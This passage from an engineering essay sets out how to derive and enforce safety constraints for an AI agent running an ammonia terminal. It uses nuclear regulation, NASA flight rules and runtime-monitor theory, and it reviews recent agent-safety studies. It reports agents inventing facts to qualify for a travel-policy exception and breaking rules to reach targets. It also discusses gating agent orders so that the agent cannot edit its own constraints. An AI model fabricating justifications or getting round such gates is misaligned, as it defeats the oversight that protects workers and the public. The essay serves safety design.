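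In 1968 the regulator tied the purpose of the specifications to keeping intact the physical barriers that contain radioactivity, according to a document from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is close to how an STPA analyst starts from a loss. The kinds of specification also have recognisable counterparts at the ammonia terminal:

| Kind of specification | What it covers at a reactor | Counterpart at the terminal |
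|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A process variable that must stay within bounds to protect a barrier | The tank's fill limit |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection acts | The level at which the trip closes the inlet |
| Limiting condition for operation | The least that equipment must be able to do while the plant runs | Pressure relief in service |
| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A regular test of the level trip |
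| Design feature | Materials or layout that would affect safety if someone altered them | The tank's volume and steel |
| Administrative control | Organisation, procedures, records and reviews | Who confirms that a line is closed |

The setting for automatic protection shows how one number follows from another. It has to act early enough to correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. At the terminal, if liquid enters the tank at rate $q$ and the inlet valve takes a time $t_{\text{close}}$ to shut, the volume at which the trip acts must satisfy

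$$V_{\text{trip}} \le V_{\text{limit}} - q\, t_{\text{close}}.$$

If the flow is one cubic metre a minute and the valve takes two minutes to close, the trip must act at least two cubic metres below the fill limit. A faster pump would need a larger margin.

An applicant must submit a summary of the reasons for the specifications, but the reasons do not become part of the specifications. This separation would also suit an AI agent. A gate can enforce the constraint while engineers keep the reason on file in case someone wants to change the constraint. If the agent could set a constraint aside whenever it judged that the reason did not apply, it could rationalize ignoring it.

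A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and the owner can't restart it until the NRC agrees. When a reactor does not meet a limiting condition for operation, the operators must either shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. Under the same regulation, a fuel reprocessing plant that exceeds a safety limit must correct the problem or shut down the affected process, unless shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety. The terminal needs a similar exception, because stopping the flow to a ship can overfill the tank (U-7).

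Even this system does not rely on analysis alone. The NRC can add any specification it considers appropriate. The regulation also requires limiting conditions for operation for instruments that detect damage to the reactor's coolant boundary, the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, and the equipment that limits an accident. It requires them too for anything that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety. Operating experience can therefore lead to a binding constraint that the original analysts missed.

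Procedures guide the daily work within these limits. For example, a procedure may set the order in which operators start a set of pumps. The specifications cover how a plant manages its procedures but don't need to contain every step. A team can therefore improve a clumsy step without amending the licence, as long as the plant still meets its specifications.

### Departing from a constraint in an emergency

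Nobody can foresee every emergency, so the NRC allows a plant's staff to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x) (eCFR), the action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and no permitted action that would protect them as well can be immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

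The NRC adopted this provision in 1983, and some plants later disagreed about who should decide. The NRC's draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If someone more senior is available, that person decides, and needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval as well, and the NRC allowed plants to keep that stricter arrangement.

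The template has an advantage for a site with an AI agent because it requires both authority and knowledge of the equipment. A terminal manager can outrank the shift supervisor and still not know which valve is leaking. The agent could quickly search for an action that satisfies every constraint, which might make the departure unnecessary. If it found none, it could propose the departure, but a person would have to approve it first.

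Some emergencies leave no time for approval, so the analysts have to decide on the response in advance, as they did for the terminal's constraints R-1 to R-3. Outside emergencies, NRC staff can use a separate process to refrain from enforcing a limiting condition for operation at a power reactor. An operator who merely finds a specification inconvenient can therefore ask the staff for relief, and is less tempted to call the inconvenience an emergency.

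### Flight rules with and without a hazard

Space agencies keep both kinds of instruction in the same book. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) contains the special rules for one Space Shuttle mission to the International Space Station. Some of its rules are tagged HC, for hazard control, including those for choosing a landing site, limiting the loads on the docked spacecraft and deciding whether to go ahead with the rendezvous. A rule on which laptops the crew should use first does not have this tag.

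The tag marks a rule that controls a hazard, as a warning to anyone who wants to change it. A rule without the tag can still be important. The rule on engine burns during undocking has no tag, although a bad burn next to a space station could be dangerous. The tags alone also don't show whether somebody looked for a hazard behind an untagged rule and found none, or never looked.

Curated operating rules can also be under strict change control. Every change to NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006), which covers a single mission, goes through a formal procedure, and the opening pages list the request behind each one. The annex also has a signature page for flight directors, the managers of the shuttle and station programmes, and Russian and Canadian representatives. Where the mission's rules conflict with the general volumes, the mission's rules take precedence, but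 only as a waiver for that flight. The terminal could likewise limit any exception the supervisor grants to one ship, so that the exception does not become the normal way to load the next.

### AI systems built on collected rules

Most recent attempts to make AI agents follow written safety knowledge start from existing rules. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 203 rules for laboratory robots: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from standard hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 20 from chemical safety references and 50 written by experts. They added paraphrases to make 812 examples, then used these to train a language model to turn a rule into a structured record. A program converts the record into a check on the robot's next action.

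One of the rules prohibits mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Its record lists the two substances, the actions to check (pouring, transferring and mixing), and the condition that the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance. It also gives the type of rule, the severity and the response, which is to block the action. The record has no field for the hazard, which here is a release of chlorine gas. A robot can obey the rule without that information, but a chemist would need it to decide when the rule could be relaxed or which other mixtures it should cover.

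Yang and colleagues tested the system on rules from sources they had left out of its training. In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8 per cent when the trained system translated the rules for the robot's guard, and 39.5 per cent when the original, untrained language model did. The trained system's version of a rule's condition exactly matched the human annotators' version in only 23.1 per cent of cases, although a differently worded condition may still work. The rate of unsafe events alone doesn't show how many came from badly translated rules and how many from hazards that no rule mentioned.

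*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole manuals for office work. Its main example is a company travel policy that requires an agent to check the distance before booking a trip, forbids flights of less than 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason for business class or never booked anything.

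MENTOR checks each proposed step against a formal version of the manual. It blocks steps that violate the manual and suggests steps that would move the task closer to completion. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished before it has fulfilled every duty. In tests on eight kinds of work, MENTOR raised the compliance of small open models above that of commercial models without it.

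The open duties partly address the terminal's problem with missing orders (U-6). MENTOR can remind an agent that it still has to stop a transfer and keep the agent from finishing until it has, but MENTOR can't stop the pump itself.

Language models write both the formal version of the manual and the cases that test it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two doesn't prove that no requirement is missing. Even a perfect translation would cover only the hazards that the manual's writers knew about, so an agent could comply fully with the manual and still cause an accident.

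*GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) has an AI system write its own rules from experience. In the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, a fast language model steers a spacecraft that must approach a target while avoiding a guard. Between batches of runs, a more powerful model reviews mostly runs that went badly, but sometimes successful ones, and then adds, changes or removes rules in a playbook. The system tries several versions of the playbook and favours those with better scores.

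The score combines the closest distance to the target with the closest distance to the guard, both in metres:

$$S = d_{\text{target}}^2 + \frac{10^6}{d_{\text{guard}} + 0.1}.$$

Over 20 runs, the best playbook scored significantly better (lower) than an empty one in three of the four scenarios. In all four, the first revision identified the same mistake: the spacecraft kept chasing the target while the guard closed in. Later revisions did not always help. In one scenario, the average score was about 150 times worse with the fourth version than with the third.

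The fourth scenario, where the gain was not significant, shows a difference between a rule that earns a good score and a safety constraint. The best playbook reduced the average closest distance to the target from 311 metres to 11, but it also let the guard come closer, at 14.6 metres instead of 20.9. The scoring formula permits this because a gain on the target can outweigh a greater danger from the guard. A safety constraint would instead set a minimum distance from the guard, and the playbook would contain the best approach that keeps that distance.

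An agent can safely learn from bad runs in a game, but at the terminal, the first bad run with an open flange could kill a technician. A simulator would avoid that, but only if its builders already knew about the hazard and included flanges that are open while the record shows no active task.

Google DeepMind has used language models to write sets of rules for robots, which it calls constitutions, partly from hospital injury reports. It developed them alongside ASIMOV, a benchmark for judging whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable. An injury is a loss, so these rules start where a hazard analysis starts. However, they usually omit the steps between the loss and the rule, which identify the controller that gave the order, its model of the situation and the feedback it lacked. A rule against leaving hot pans near children is sound, but an engineer still has to work out how the robot would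 detect a child in the kitchen.

### Four cases at the terminal

Suppose the terminal's crews have worked for years with these rules, labelled B for the book they come from:

- B-1: Do not use a line that has an active maintenance task.
- B-2: If anything about a transfer is in doubt, stop it.
- B-3: Wait half an hour after a ship ties up before loading it.
- B-4: On cold mornings, read the tank level at the local gauge.
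- B-5: Load a ship only when its delivery papers are signed.

The analysts can't connect B-3 to any of the terminal's hazards. Its half-hour wait may date from a time when customs officers needed that long to inspect a ship's documents. If they now do this online and the wait has no other purpose, the supervisor can drop the rule. But the wait may also give the ship's crew time to test the emergency shutoff valve. In that case the analysis is missing a hazard, which is that a ship taking on ammonia can't stop the flow. Because the analysts may have overlooked a hazard like this, they should ask the ship-loading team before they delete any rule.

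None of the five rules covers the age of a level reading. The crews never needed such a rule because they read the current level from a gauge, but the agent relies on readings that can be five minutes old. Replacing the crews with an agent created this gap even though the piping stayed the same. The missing rule could eventually come from experience, but only after the tank had overfilled at least once.

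**An order can obey every rule and still be hazardous.** While the factory is filling the tank and a ship is loading, the agent receives an odd reading from the loading line and stops the flow to the ship, as B-2 requires. With the liquid at the fill limit, this is the unsafe order U-7, so following the rule leads to the hazard. An experienced operator would probably understand that the rule assumes stopping is safe, and would stop the factory's flow first.

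Staying safe can require breaking a rule. Suppose the pressure relief fails while the tank is nearly full, and nobody can repair it before the next day. R-3 requires the terminal to empty the tank, which takes about eight hours. A suitable ship is at the berth, but an office will not sign its papers until morning. Obeying B-5 would mean waiting for the papers, which would leave the tank without relief all night. The supervisor should approve the transfer and deal with the papers later.

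The emergency does not suspend the other constraints. Somebody still has to confirm that the loading line is closed (C-2.1), because the check adds only a few minutes to eight hours of pumping. If a fire kept everyone away from the line but a camera showed every flange in place, the supervisor might depart from C-2.1 as well. The trace would help with that decision, since it shows that C-2.1 exists to keep ammonia out of open lines (SC-2). The camera is another way to do that, though perhaps less reliable. B-5 has no such trace, so an agent could not tell from the rulebook whether unsigned papers are a legal formality or a sign that the ship isn't fit to carry ammonia.

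### Are collected rules enough for an agent?

The argument that they are not has four premises:

1. A collected rulebook covers the situations that its authors have met or imagined.
2. People who use the rulebook rely on their own judgement in other situations.
3. An AI agent will also meet other situations, and it will not reliably judge them well.
4. In a high-consequence operation, one bad judgement can cause a severe, irreversible loss.

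It follows that a rulebook which is adequate for people may be inadequate for an agent.

Like a rulebook, a hazard analysis covers only what its analysts imagined, and nobody can prove it complete. But the analysts have to fill in a cell for every order and every type of error. The terminal's analysts found U-7 because they had to ask when an order to stop could be unsafe. A rulebook has no blank cells to show where a rule might be missing.

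The nuclear provision for emergencies supports the claim that people fill gaps with judgement. It relies on a trained person to recognise that the specifications no longer protect the public. Not every operator judges well, and people sometimes cause accidents by following bad rules, but the argument requires only that people use judgement to handle some cases the rulebook does not cover.

The most disputable point is whether an agent would catch them too. A language model has probably been trained on more manuals than any technician could read, and it might well flag a problem with B-2 if told about both flows. But the agents in the MENTOR study invented facts to qualify for the travel policy's exception for urgent trips, and Li and colleagues observed agents that broke rules to reach a target. Good judgement also can't supply a fact the agent lacks, as with the open flange. These results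 come from offices and simulations, so they can't give a failure rate for a plant, but they make it unwise to rely on the agent to correct the rulebook as it works.

The argument does not apply to a warehouse where mistakes only delay parcels. Collecting rules from experience may be the cheapest sensible method there.

The argument is good, but it does not show that the terminal should discard its rulebook or that derived constraints alone would be enough.

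### What rules know

Rules can hold practical knowledge that no analyst would find in a diagram. Rule B-4, for example, exposed an error in the terminal's hazard analysis. The analysis includes a level gauge that sticks at a low reading, but it treats this as a fault that affects one gauge at a random time. The crew knows that it happens in the cold. If the level trip's sensor is of the same type, both may stick on the same morning, so the trip is not independent of the gauge.

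Rules also save time in an emergency. A *minimum equipment list* specifies which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs. People make these decisions beforehand, when no passengers are waiting. *Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* groups the lists with flight rules as "safety pre-determined decisions". A technician who smells ammonia should not have to derive the correct response from a list of losses. The same applies to an agent that has seconds to act, provided somebody has checked that the prepared response is safe in that situation.

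Some people would go further and treat a rule's survival as evidence that it works. This is reasonable for frequent problems. If pumps used to jam every month and have not jammed since a new rule came in ten years ago, the rule probably deserves the credit, unless the pumps changed too. Survival proves little about rare losses. Suppose an accident would happen once in 50 years on average, and a rule does nothing to prevent it. The chance of going 20 years without an accident is still

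$$e^{-20/50} \approx 0.67.$$

Two out of three terminals with this useless rule could therefore go 20 years without an accident. A supervisor at one of them might sincerely recommend the rule, and a company that collects rules from many sites could copy it into an agent's instructions.

### Tracing a rulebook to hazards

Analysts can check a plant's rulebook and hazard analysis against each other. They first rewrite each rule to name a controller, an order and a context. B-1 becomes "the agent must not start a transfer through a line that has an active maintenance task". They then trace what could happen if the agent broke the rule, from an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. They also ask what could happen if the agent obeyed the rule in the worst conditions, because otherwise they would miss the danger in B-2.

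| Rule | Related unsafe control action | What the trace shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1: active task | U-2 | The record can miss an open flange. | Replace the rule with C-2.1. |
| B-2: stop if in doubt | Helps against U-6 and U-8 but can cause U-7 | The rule does not separate flow into the tank from flow out of it. | State which flow to stop first. |
| B-3: half an hour's wait | None found | The reason is unknown. | Ask the ship-loading team before changing the rule. |
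| B-4: local gauge in the cold | U-6 | Cold may disable the gauge and the trip together. | Repeat the fourth step and check the trip's sensor. |
| B-5: signed papers | None found | The reason seems to be commercial. | Confirm this, and let the supervisor waive the rule in an emergency. |

Next, the analysts reverse the comparison and look for a rule that covers each constraint. They find none for C-8.1, which limits the age of a level reading, or for SC-1.1, which requires a stop order to work even when the pump is in local mode. A new rule would be a poor way to fill the second gap because the agent can't make the pump respond by obeying an instruction. An engineer has to change the equipment.

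A large rulebook may contain hundreds of rules, and a language model could draft the traces. However, it can produce a plausible hazard for almost any rule. For B-3, it might generate a convincing explanation that the hose needs half an hour to reach the right temperature, even if the rule came from the customs office. The analysts should therefore treat a drafted reason as a guess until an old incident report, a manual or a crew member supports it. If they can't confirm it, they should record the reason as unknown, which is more useful to the next engineer than a false explanation.

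Once the traces exist, the terminal can decide who may change what. The supervisor can drop B-3 if it turns out to be a customs habit. Changing C-2.1 requires an engineer to check what else keeps ammonia out of open lines, and the people who would be held responsible for a death to approve the change. The agent may propose either change, but A-5 prevents it from editing the list that the gate reads.

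## What makes a constraint enforceable

The list that the gate reads can contain only constraints that can be checked while the plant is running. SC-1, which requires the liquid in the tank to stay at or below the fill limit, does not qualify yet. The analysts have traced it to three losses, but it doesn't specify which order the gate should refuse, at what reading to refuse it, or what to do if the level gauge stops reporting.

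Requirements for AI agents are often too vague to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely or securely. Of these, 61 per cent state no requirement, and another 24 per cent give only a goal, such as refusing unsafe requests, without defining "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks contain rules that somebody could check against a record of the agent's actions. One rule forbids an airline's AI agent from cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. A program can check compliance by looking up the flights.

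### Four conditions

A constraint on an agent's orders is enforceable if it meets four conditions. "The tank shall not be overfilled" meets none of them.

| Condition | What the sentence leaves open | What the terminal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| It refers to something the terminal can measure in time. | How full is too full, and on which instrument? | The level gauge's reading, its age and its error |
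| It names the order it governs. | Which orders could break it? | Starting and stopping a transfer into the tank |
| It specifies who checks. | Each team could assume that another one does. | A level controller separate from the agent |
| It specifies what happens when data are missing. | A silent gauge can look like a steady level. | The controller assumes that the tank has kept filling at full flow. |

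"In time" depends on how fast the hazard develops. A laboratory can measure the water content of ammonia precisely, but a result that arrives after an hour can't stop a transfer that takes ten minutes. The checker has to be something other than the agent, for the reasons behind A-5, and the next section discusses where to put it.

People tend to forget the condition about missing data because they write constraints with a working plant in mind. Computer scientists study missing data as a separate problem. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor for systems whose messages to it may arrive late or never. At the terminal, the missing message could be the report that the tank is nearly full.

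### The fill limit as a number

Suppose the owners have replaced the supply pump. The new one fills the tank at five cubic metres a minute instead of one, and the data system now forwards a level reading every two minutes instead of every five. The fill limit is 425 cubic metres, which is 85 per cent of the tank's 500.

Like the level trip, the controller has to act before the liquid reaches the limit, but it has more delays to allow for. The reading may be two minutes old, the controller may need a minute to decide, and the inlet valve takes a minute to close. The gauge may also read five cubic metres too low. If $q$ is the inflow and $e$ the gauge's error, the reading at which the controller must order the stop is

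$$V_{\text{stop}} = V_{\text{limit}} - q\,(t_{\text{age}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{close}}) - e = 425 - 5 \times 4 - 5 = 400.$$

That is 80 per cent of the tank. Working forwards gives the same answer. When the gauge shows 400, the tank may actually hold 405. It would then hold 415 two minutes later, 420 after the decision, and 425 once the valve has closed.

If readings can be six minutes old, the total delay is eight minutes and the figure falls to 425 − 40 − 5 = 380 cubic metres, or 76 per cent. A controller that still used 400 could let the tank reach 445, 20 over the limit, even with every component working as designed.

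The margin can leave permitted space unused. If the gauge reads five too high instead of too low and the reading is fresh, a stop ordered at 400 leaves the tank at 405, with 20 cubic metres of permitted space empty. The owners can recover some of that space with a better gauge, fresher data or a slower pump.

A fixed figure of 400 doesn't cover a gauge that stops reporting at 390. The controller can handle this by using the actual age $a$ of the last reading. It orders the stop as soon as

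$$V_{\text{last}} + e + q\,(a + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{close}}) \ge V_{\text{limit}}.$$

With a last reading of 390, it must order the stop when that reading is four minutes old. With a last reading of 350, it can wait until the reading is 12 minutes old, which may give somebody time to find the fault. A small program can therefore evaluate C-8.1, the constraint on old level readings, every second. This works only if no more than five cubic metres a minute can enter the tank, an assumption the plant has to monitor.

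An order to start a transfer needs a different check. If nothing is flowing, the age of the reading hardly matters. The gate takes the limit and subtracts the reading, the gauge error and the one minute of flow that passes while the valve closes. At a reading of 300, this leaves 425 − 300 − 5 − 5 = 115 cubic metres. The gate can accept an order for 110 and refuse one for 120, provided the equipment measures the flow and stops the transfer itself.

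### Rules that a refusal can enforce

A gate can perform the start check by refusing an order, but the stop check has to issue an order, which a gate cannot do however well the constraint is written.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". A safety property in this sense need not involve danger. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a certain file.

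Let σ be a run, meaning a finite or endless sequence of steps, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A set *P* of acceptable runs is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P.$$

Under an enforceable constraint, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. This follows from the monitor's limits. It observes only one run, so it must evaluate that run by itself. It has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will repair it. It must also decide after a finite number of steps.

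C-2.1 is a safety property because once ammonia flows through a line that nobody has confirmed closed, nothing later can undo the breach. The rule "whoever opens a drain valve must eventually close it" is not a safety property, because however long the valve has been open, somebody could still close it. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

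"Close the drain valve within ten minutes" is a safety property because the deadline makes a breach final. But a monitor that can only halt things still can't enforce it. Schneider explains that time keeps passing after the monitor stops a program.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using his monitors in safety-critical systems. That seems right for constraints like C-2.1 if the gate covers every way of starting a flow. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending has to include them all. At the terminal, a gate on the agent's network would miss flows started from the local pump panel.

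For other constraints, a plant differs from a program because the tank can keep filling after the agent is halted. In Schneider's theory, forbidding more than necessary never breaks a safety property, although it may make the program useless. At the terminal, however, a gate that refused every order, including the order to stop, would let the tank overfill.

### Actions a gate can prevent, cause or only observe

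*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can halt a program, withhold its actions and insert actions of their own. It proves that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

One enforcement method works like a database transaction. The monitor withholds the program's steps, reports to the program that they have succeeded, and releases them together once they form an acceptable sequence. This works for rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points, because the monitor can release the withheld steps at each of those points.

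The terminal could use this for valve line-ups. If the agent sends valve commands one at a time, a half-finished line-up might connect the tank to a branch that a crew has open (U-5). A gate could collect the commands until the line-up is complete, check it as a whole, and close the branch before opening the main route.

Ligatti and colleagues describe actions for which the method fails. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. It can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that needs a secret key it lacks. Physical work has many such actions. A gate can't pretend to open a valve when the agent needs to see whether the pressure falls. If it withholds a stop order for one minute, another five cubic metres flow in. It also can't insert an action it has no means to perform, such as turning a hand valve.

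*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a failure or the tick of a clock. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure, by watching for failures, counting ticks and blocking logins. But a monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three units of time after a request, because the rule is broken when the clock ticks, and the monitor can't prevent that.

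Analysts can apply this criterion quickly by finding the last event before the breach becomes final. For "No transfer may start within half an hour of a gas alarm", that event is an order to start, so the constraint can be enforced by refusing the order. For "the inlet must close before the liquid passes 425 cubic metres", it is the liquid rising, which can't be refused, so something has to close the inlet beforehand.

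The obvious next step is a monitor that acts by itself. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, built one for data protection rules. It blocks the use of personal data if nobody has given consent or claimed a legal ground. If a user asks for data to be deleted and the system has not done so within the 30 days allowed, the monitor orders the deletion just before the deadline. For this to work, the interval *t* between two ticks of the clock must satisfy

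$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E,$$

where the terms on the right are the time the system needs to report and respond, the time for a message each way, and the monitor's own computing time. A deletion is almost instantaneous compared with 30 days. A valve that takes a minute to close is not instantaneous compared with a tank that fills in minutes, so the terminal's controller has to act at 400 cubic metres to meet a limit of 425.

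For the terminal, the three categories look like this:

| Event | Can a gate prevent it? | Can a gate cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's start order reaches the pump. | Yes | Yes, but it should not need to. |
| The inlet valve closes. | Yes, by withholding the order | Yes, if it has its own connection to the valve |
| A technician closes a hand valve. | No | No, it can only ask. |
| A minute passes and the liquid rises. | No | No |

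Whether a constraint can be enforced depends on the equipment. If an inlet valve can be controlled only through the agent's software, no gate can close it when the agent fails to. An engineer can make the constraint enforceable by running a cable that connects the gate directly to the valve.

### Orders that never come

Suppose the sun heats the tank and the pressure climbs. The agent should open a remote valve to release vapour into a scrubber, a vessel in which water absorbs the ammonia, but it doesn't. The pressure keeps rising, and a gate can't help by refusing orders, just as it can't when a stop order is missing (U-6).

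The most reliable remedy is for something other than the agent to open the path. Spring-loaded relief valves, which were in use long before computers, do this without a command. The level controller does the same for the inlet.

Another remedy is to attach the duty to an earlier order. A gate can't make the agent stop a transfer, but it can refuse to start one that has no stop built into it. The typed start command has an "End" field for this purpose. "The agent must stop the transfer" becomes "the agent must not start a transfer without an automatic end", which is a safety property that a refusal can enforce. This works only if the agent's own order begins the danger, so it doesn't cover a tank heated by the sun.

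The terminal could also run the pump only while the agent holds a signal on. An agent crash would then also interrupt a transfer that is emptying the loading line, so the analysts have to decide for each transfer whether to use this design.

### From requirements to a formal check

Doshi and colleagues published a method in January 2026 that combines several of these ideas. They adapt STPA by listing the people a system affects and deriving losses from what each person values. They then translate the resulting requirements into specifications that a program can evaluate.

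In one calendar example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email. The agent's emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, but a program can't judge what is essential, so the specification uses privacy labels. Event details are labelled private from anyone not attending, anything the agent derives from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

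Doshi and colleagues then assign each rule to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Calendar agent | A counterpart at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details may not go into an email. | No transfer may start through a line that nobody has confirmed closed. |
| Require | After each change, one email must go to every participant. | The inlet must close when the reading reaches 400 cubic metres. |
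| Allow | The first notification after a change needs no approval. | A transfer that fits the tank and uses a confirmed line needs no approval. |
| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private details. | The supervisor decides when two sources disagree about a line. |

The tiers reserve human approval for uncertain cases, because users who must approve everything soon stop reading the requests. A label can also be "unsure", which sends the question to the user. The terminal's maintenance software could mark tasks only as active or closed, and needed a third value like this.

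Doshi and colleagues tested the rules by describing the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. The Alloy Analyzer searches every possible run up to a set size, but none larger, for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were absent, and found none when they were added. Useful runs, such as moving a meeting and notifying the participants, were still possible under the rules.

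It also covers only what the model contains. In a model of the terminal that allows a flange to stay open after its task is closed, the Analyzer could find U-2 in four steps: a crew opens the flange, the crew closes the task, a ship arrives, and the agent starts the transfer. If the modeller had assumed that a closed task means a closed line, the same search would find nothing wrong.

The sequence of work, the four tiers, the "unsure" label and the test of whether useful runs survive apply to physical work too, but the guarantee applies less well. A calendar stays the same between the agent's actions, its software registers every change, and an email sent an hour late does little harm. At the terminal, the tank keeps filling between orders, crews change the plant without touching the network, and a late stop is itself the breach. The "require" tier is therefore much harder to enforce there.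 Doshi and colleagues say that in safety-critical settings agents may warrant very limited autonomy or none.

### Limits for warehouse robots

In a physical example from an MIT workshop in March 2026, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applied STPA to robots that carry goods through warehouses where people work. Negri leads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics.

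Two of the constraints concern people nearby. A robot must stay farther from any person than its braking distance. It must also drive no faster than 1.0 metre a second within two metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 within one metre. From these and the causes he found, Negri derived requirements for particular controllers:

- The motion controller must order a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance in 95 per cent of cases, and always within 150.
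- If a sensor degrades or the input looks unfamiliar, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres a second or less within two seconds.
- The receiver must acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the sender must repeat the command up to three times if it does not.

These constraints specify an order, a controller and a time limit, and the second also covers bad data. The time limit matters for the same reason as at the tank. In one of Negri's scenarios, a system for 20 robots grows to 50, and its delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any part failing. At two metres a second, a robot travels about 4 centimetres in 22 milliseconds and 36 centimetres in 180. The limits may still be too loose, since Negri's list of unsafe actions includes a 150-millisecond delay as an example of stopping too late.

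The bigger weakness is that the 100-millisecond deadline starts only when the robot detects a person. If the robot fails to recognise somebody, perhaps because its training data included too few people in yellow vests, it can hit that person without breaking the requirement. A separate requirement sets a detection rate of at least 98 per cent over 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow up to 1,000 misses. Tests can establish such a rate, but a gate can't check it while a robot is driving.

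Negri also lists stopping for too long as an unsafe control action, because a robot that can't move delays work in the warehouse. His proposed supervisor therefore has four levels of response, whereas the original design could only continue or make an emergency stop. Similarly, if level readings at the terminal start arriving six minutes late, the controller could cut the inflow to one cubic metre a minute. Only 8 cubic metres would then flow in during the eight minutes of delay, instead of 40, so the stopping point would be 412 cubic metres instead of 380.

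According to the presentation, the new design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, in the sense that it includes a component for each one. Simulation was still under way, and a 30-day pilot with ten robots had no date yet.

### When a refusal is the hazard

A gate's refusals can be unsafe control actions too. Suppose the level gauge fails while the tank is over its limit. A rule that refuses every transfer without a fresh level reading would also refuse the transfer that R-1 requires to lower the level. The rule should apply only to transfers into the tank.

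A refusal can also endanger people who don't know about it. For example, the agent orders a transfer to empty the loading line before a crew opens it, and the gate refuses because nobody has confirmed that the line is closed. The refusal is correct, but if the crew's schedule still shows the line as empty from ten o'clock, the crew may unbolt a flange with ammonia behind it. The gate has to report the refusal to the agent and to everyone whose work depends on the order.

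In the theory, a monitor is sound if it lets no violation through, and transparent if it leaves acceptable runs alone. A gate with exact and immediate information could be both. The terminal has to choose because its gauge may be wrong by five cubic metres and two minutes out of date. It leaves 20 cubic metres of space unused to keep the gate sound.

Whether the gate should block a doubtful order depends on what the plant does while the order waits. If the pump is off and the valves are closed, refusing a doubtful start leaves the plant as it was. If the tank is filling, withholding a doubtful stop lets the level keep rising, so the gate should let the stop through. The exception is a stop to a ship's loading (U-7), where the gate should close the tank's inlet first.

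Rules that are sensible individually can also conflict. Schneider notes that monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. Adding a rule is therefore easy, but each addition leaves fewer permitted orders. If the pressure relief fails while a gas cloud keeps everyone away from the loading line, R-3 requires the terminal to empty the tank, but C-2.1 blocks the only way to do so. Analysts can search a model of the terminal for such states, as Doshi and colleagues searched for leaks, and decide beforehand which constraint to relax and who approves it.

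### Constraints that no gate can check

Hong and colleagues also counted how many written requirements a fixed program can enforce, using rules for a customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Of the 126 requirements, 93 were enforceable, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing a request with a database entry.

The programs could enforce the smallest share of requirements for the medical assistant, 34 of 57. Language models wrote those requirements, and some were a small sample of the 5,138 candidates from an automated STPA, so the set may not resemble what a hospital would require. The requirements the programs couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and words that need common sense to interpret.

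Some constraints become enforceable when rewritten. For example, one rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but it will turn away customers who ask for their money back in other words. Similarly, a terminal could replace "send nobody up the tank in threatening weather" with a maximum wind speed and a minimum distance to the nearest lightning. These limits don't cover ice on the ladder, so the engineer should record what they leave out and keep the original constraint for the people who plan the work.

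Other constraints resist rewording, for different reasons:

| Constraint | Why a gate can't check it | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
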